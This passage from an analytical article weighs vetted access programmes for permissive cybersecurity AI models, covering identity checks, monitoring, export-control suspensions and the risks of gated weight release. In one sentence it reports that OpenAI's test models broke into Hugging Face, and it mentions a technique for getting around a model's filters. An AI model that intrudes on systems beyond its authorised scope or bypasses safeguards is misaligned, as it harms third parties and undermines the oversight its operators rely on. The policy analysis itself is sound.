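Researchers outside the United States have less access. Anthropic said in September that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although it was working with the government to give foreign partners access. However, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

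The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page says the company considers the laws where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. These concerns are sensible, but they can exclude an honest analyst for reasons the analyst can't change.

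### Approval during an emergency

Hugging Face had already turned to an open-weight model when OpenAI made its offer. Anthropic's target time for Defense Access has since fallen from seven business days in October to two days. Even two days, though quick for an identity check, is slow for a company that is losing data.

After approval, an administrator still has to switch the access on for most business accounts, and customers who use Claude through a cloud provider wait about five more business days for Mythos. A hospital might instead call in a security firm, but the firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients, which takes about a week. Anthropic's page describes no faster route for an organisation under attack.

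Organisations can address this by joining in advance, which has few drawbacks for Defense Access. But those most likely to prepare have a security team, which a small clinic may not have. Providers could help by confirming an applicant's identity first, then giving them temporary access with closer monitoring while reviewing the rest of the application. Anthropic already gives Red Team applicants the lower tier during a review if they qualify for it.

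### Dishonest members, stolen accounts and insiders

Checking a user's identity reveals little about what they will do with a model. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Identity checks mainly work by making misuse riskier, because vetted users know the provider can connect a request to their name. This should deter a criminal who fears arrest, but it is less likely to deter a government's hackers, who can set up a registered company with real staff.

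Like a filter, vetting can let attackers through and turn honest users away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply, 100 of them are attackers, and the checks reject 95% of attackers and 5% of honest applicants. The programme would admit 5 attackers and reject 495 honest applicants. Stricter checks would admit fewer attackers but probably reject more honest applicants. Neither company's programme page gives rejection rates or the number of members expelled for misuse. Those figures would be more useful than a list of requirements for judging whether vetting works.

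Both companies are taking steps to protect against stolen accounts. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak members since September. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts API requests only from internet addresses that the customer has registered. From 15 December, Anthropic will require login methods that resist phishing even for Defense Access, and will stop accepting API keys there, because a thief can copy a key and use it from anywhere.

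Insiders are harder to stop, because Anthropic's background checks and limits on user numbers apply only to the two higher tiers. On a Team plan, which many small organisations use, Defense Access covers every user, so a receptionist would get the same permissions as the person who handles security.

The model itself can cause harm even when all its users are honest. OpenAI lists both misuse and misalignment as risks of running models with reduced safeguards. It gave this warning a few weeks after its own test models had broken into Hugging Face. It advises members to run such models in isolated environments, define which systems are in scope and have a separate reviewer approve risky actions. Vetted teams still need these precautions because identity checks don't prevent misalignment.

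### Work that has to stay confidential

Users must agree to monitoring to join these programmes. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes Anthropic as offering security specialists models without filters in exchange for closer surveillance.

Mythos retains data for 30 days by default, as Fable 5 does, but a penetration tester's contract may forbid sharing a client's weaknesses with anyone. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form excluded organisations with a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider keeps no data.

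Anthropic's remedy is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Automated monitoring still runs, but the data stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. The system wasn't yet generally available in early December. Until it is, organisations that already have a zero-retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the verification programme without retention. OpenAI likewise doesn't include zero retention with Daybreak, and customers who want it for GPT-6 Cyber have to set up a separate private monitoring system.

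Vetted access will probably satisfy many banks and large hospitals, but it does less for a freelance analyst without an enterprise contract. It also can't help anyone whose rules forbid sending the material to a provider. For that work, an open-weight model on a private machine remains the better choice.

### Who controls access

OpenAI wrote in April that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted to use objective criteria and automated checks instead. But OpenAI still approves or rejects each request, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models has become a competitive advantage for security companies, alongside talent and data. Both AI companies also sell security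 tools, so some of the firms they vet may be their competitors.

Published criteria reduce this problem. Anthropic's are quite specific, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. But the new application goes to the same company, and the programme page describes no appeal to anyone outside it. An independent body could hear appeals and check each applicant's identity once for several providers.

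Governments have even more power over access. When the US export controls of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, the organisations it had already vetted for Mythos 5 also lost access. But the government was worried about a technique for getting around Fable's filters, some of which were already switched off for Mythos users.

About two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (The News International, 2026) calls this a partial reversal of the order, and *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) also describes the return as limited to selected organisations. Vetting therefore helped American members get a model back a few days before the public did, but it didn't protect them from losing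 it, and the approval didn't restore access for members in other countries.

Governments have legitimate reasons to control tools that could damage power grids or help make biological weapons. The suspension lasted less than three weeks, but a defender who relied on Mythos alone would have been without it for about two weeks. The order covered only Anthropic's models, so membership of OpenAI's programme would have been a useful backup. A downloaded model would have been more dependable, since neither a company nor a government can switch it off remotely.

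### What vetted users have achieved

Glasswing partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months of the April launch. By October, the total had passed 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張*. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to finish in weeks of occasional attempts.

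OpenAI researchers used the same model to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to corrupt memory and escape one of the browser's protective barriers. OpenAI reported the flaws to Google, which issued a fix. The work was dual-use because proving that the flaws were serious required building the kind of attack that a general model would refuse to help with.

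These results don't separate the benefit of looser safeguards from the benefit of a stronger model. Atkinson compared GPT-5.6-Cyber with earlier models, and most Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview when the public had nothing comparable. A better test would give similar security teams the same model, some with standard safeguards and some with verified access, and count the flaws each group fixed.

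Flaws must also be fixed once they are found. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October, when announcing a wider security effort, that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. In June it had warned that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Access programmes that give experts a more permissive model may therefore also need to support the people who write patches, many of whom never need to write an exploit.

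### Restricting who can download the weights

A developer could try the same approach with open weights by releasing a cautious version to everyone and a more permissive one to vetted downloaders. Hugging Face already lets developers put a model in a gated repository, where people have to identify themselves, accept a licence and, if the developer wants, wait for approval.

Meta tried something similar with its first LLaMA models in February 2023. It approved researchers case by case under a non-commercial licence, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024, a Mistral model also leaked. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access and said the copy carried a watermark. A watermark can help identify who leaked a file, which may deter some people, but it can't remove copies already in circulation.

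In biology, Google DeepMind has offered the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, to academics who apply and agree to non-commercial use. These terms mostly protect commercial interests, so they are only a loose precedent for keeping a dangerous model away from attackers. In security, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks to give its vetted partners a head start, which only required keeping the weights secret for a short time.

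Leaks become more likely as a group grows. If each of N downloaders has an independent chance p of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p, the chance that any one downloader leaks the weights, is one in a thousand. With 25 downloaders, the chance of a leak is about 2.5%. With 200 it is about 18%, with 1,000 about 63%, and with 10,000 a leak is almost certain. The value of p is invented, but for any small p the risk rises with the number of downloaders. A hosted programme of 10,000 members might also contain ten dishonest ones, but the provider could close their accounts. If one of those ten had downloaded the weights instead and leaked them, any attacker could use them.

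Gating could therefore work for a few dozen well-protected laboratories, but it can't serve the hundreds of thousands of defenders Anthropic expects will need help. Developers could lower the risk by supplying the model on sealed hardware that runs it without letting anyone copy the weights. A hospital could then keep its logs on its own premises, but it would have to trust the hardware. It would also lose what makes open weights attractive, the freedom to inspect and retrain the model.

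Restricting access to the permissive version would also achieve very little for many models. If that version differs from the public one only in refusing less, an attacker can get much the same result by removing the public version's refusals.

Giving vetted users a less restricted model makes more sense where the public version lacks dangerous knowledge, for example because the developer filtered the training data. A complete version for vetted virologists would contain knowledge that attackers can't easily recreate, which also makes a leak much more serious. The developer would do better to keep the complete version on its own servers and give virologists access there, since it can then close an account if it discovers that it trusted the wrong person.
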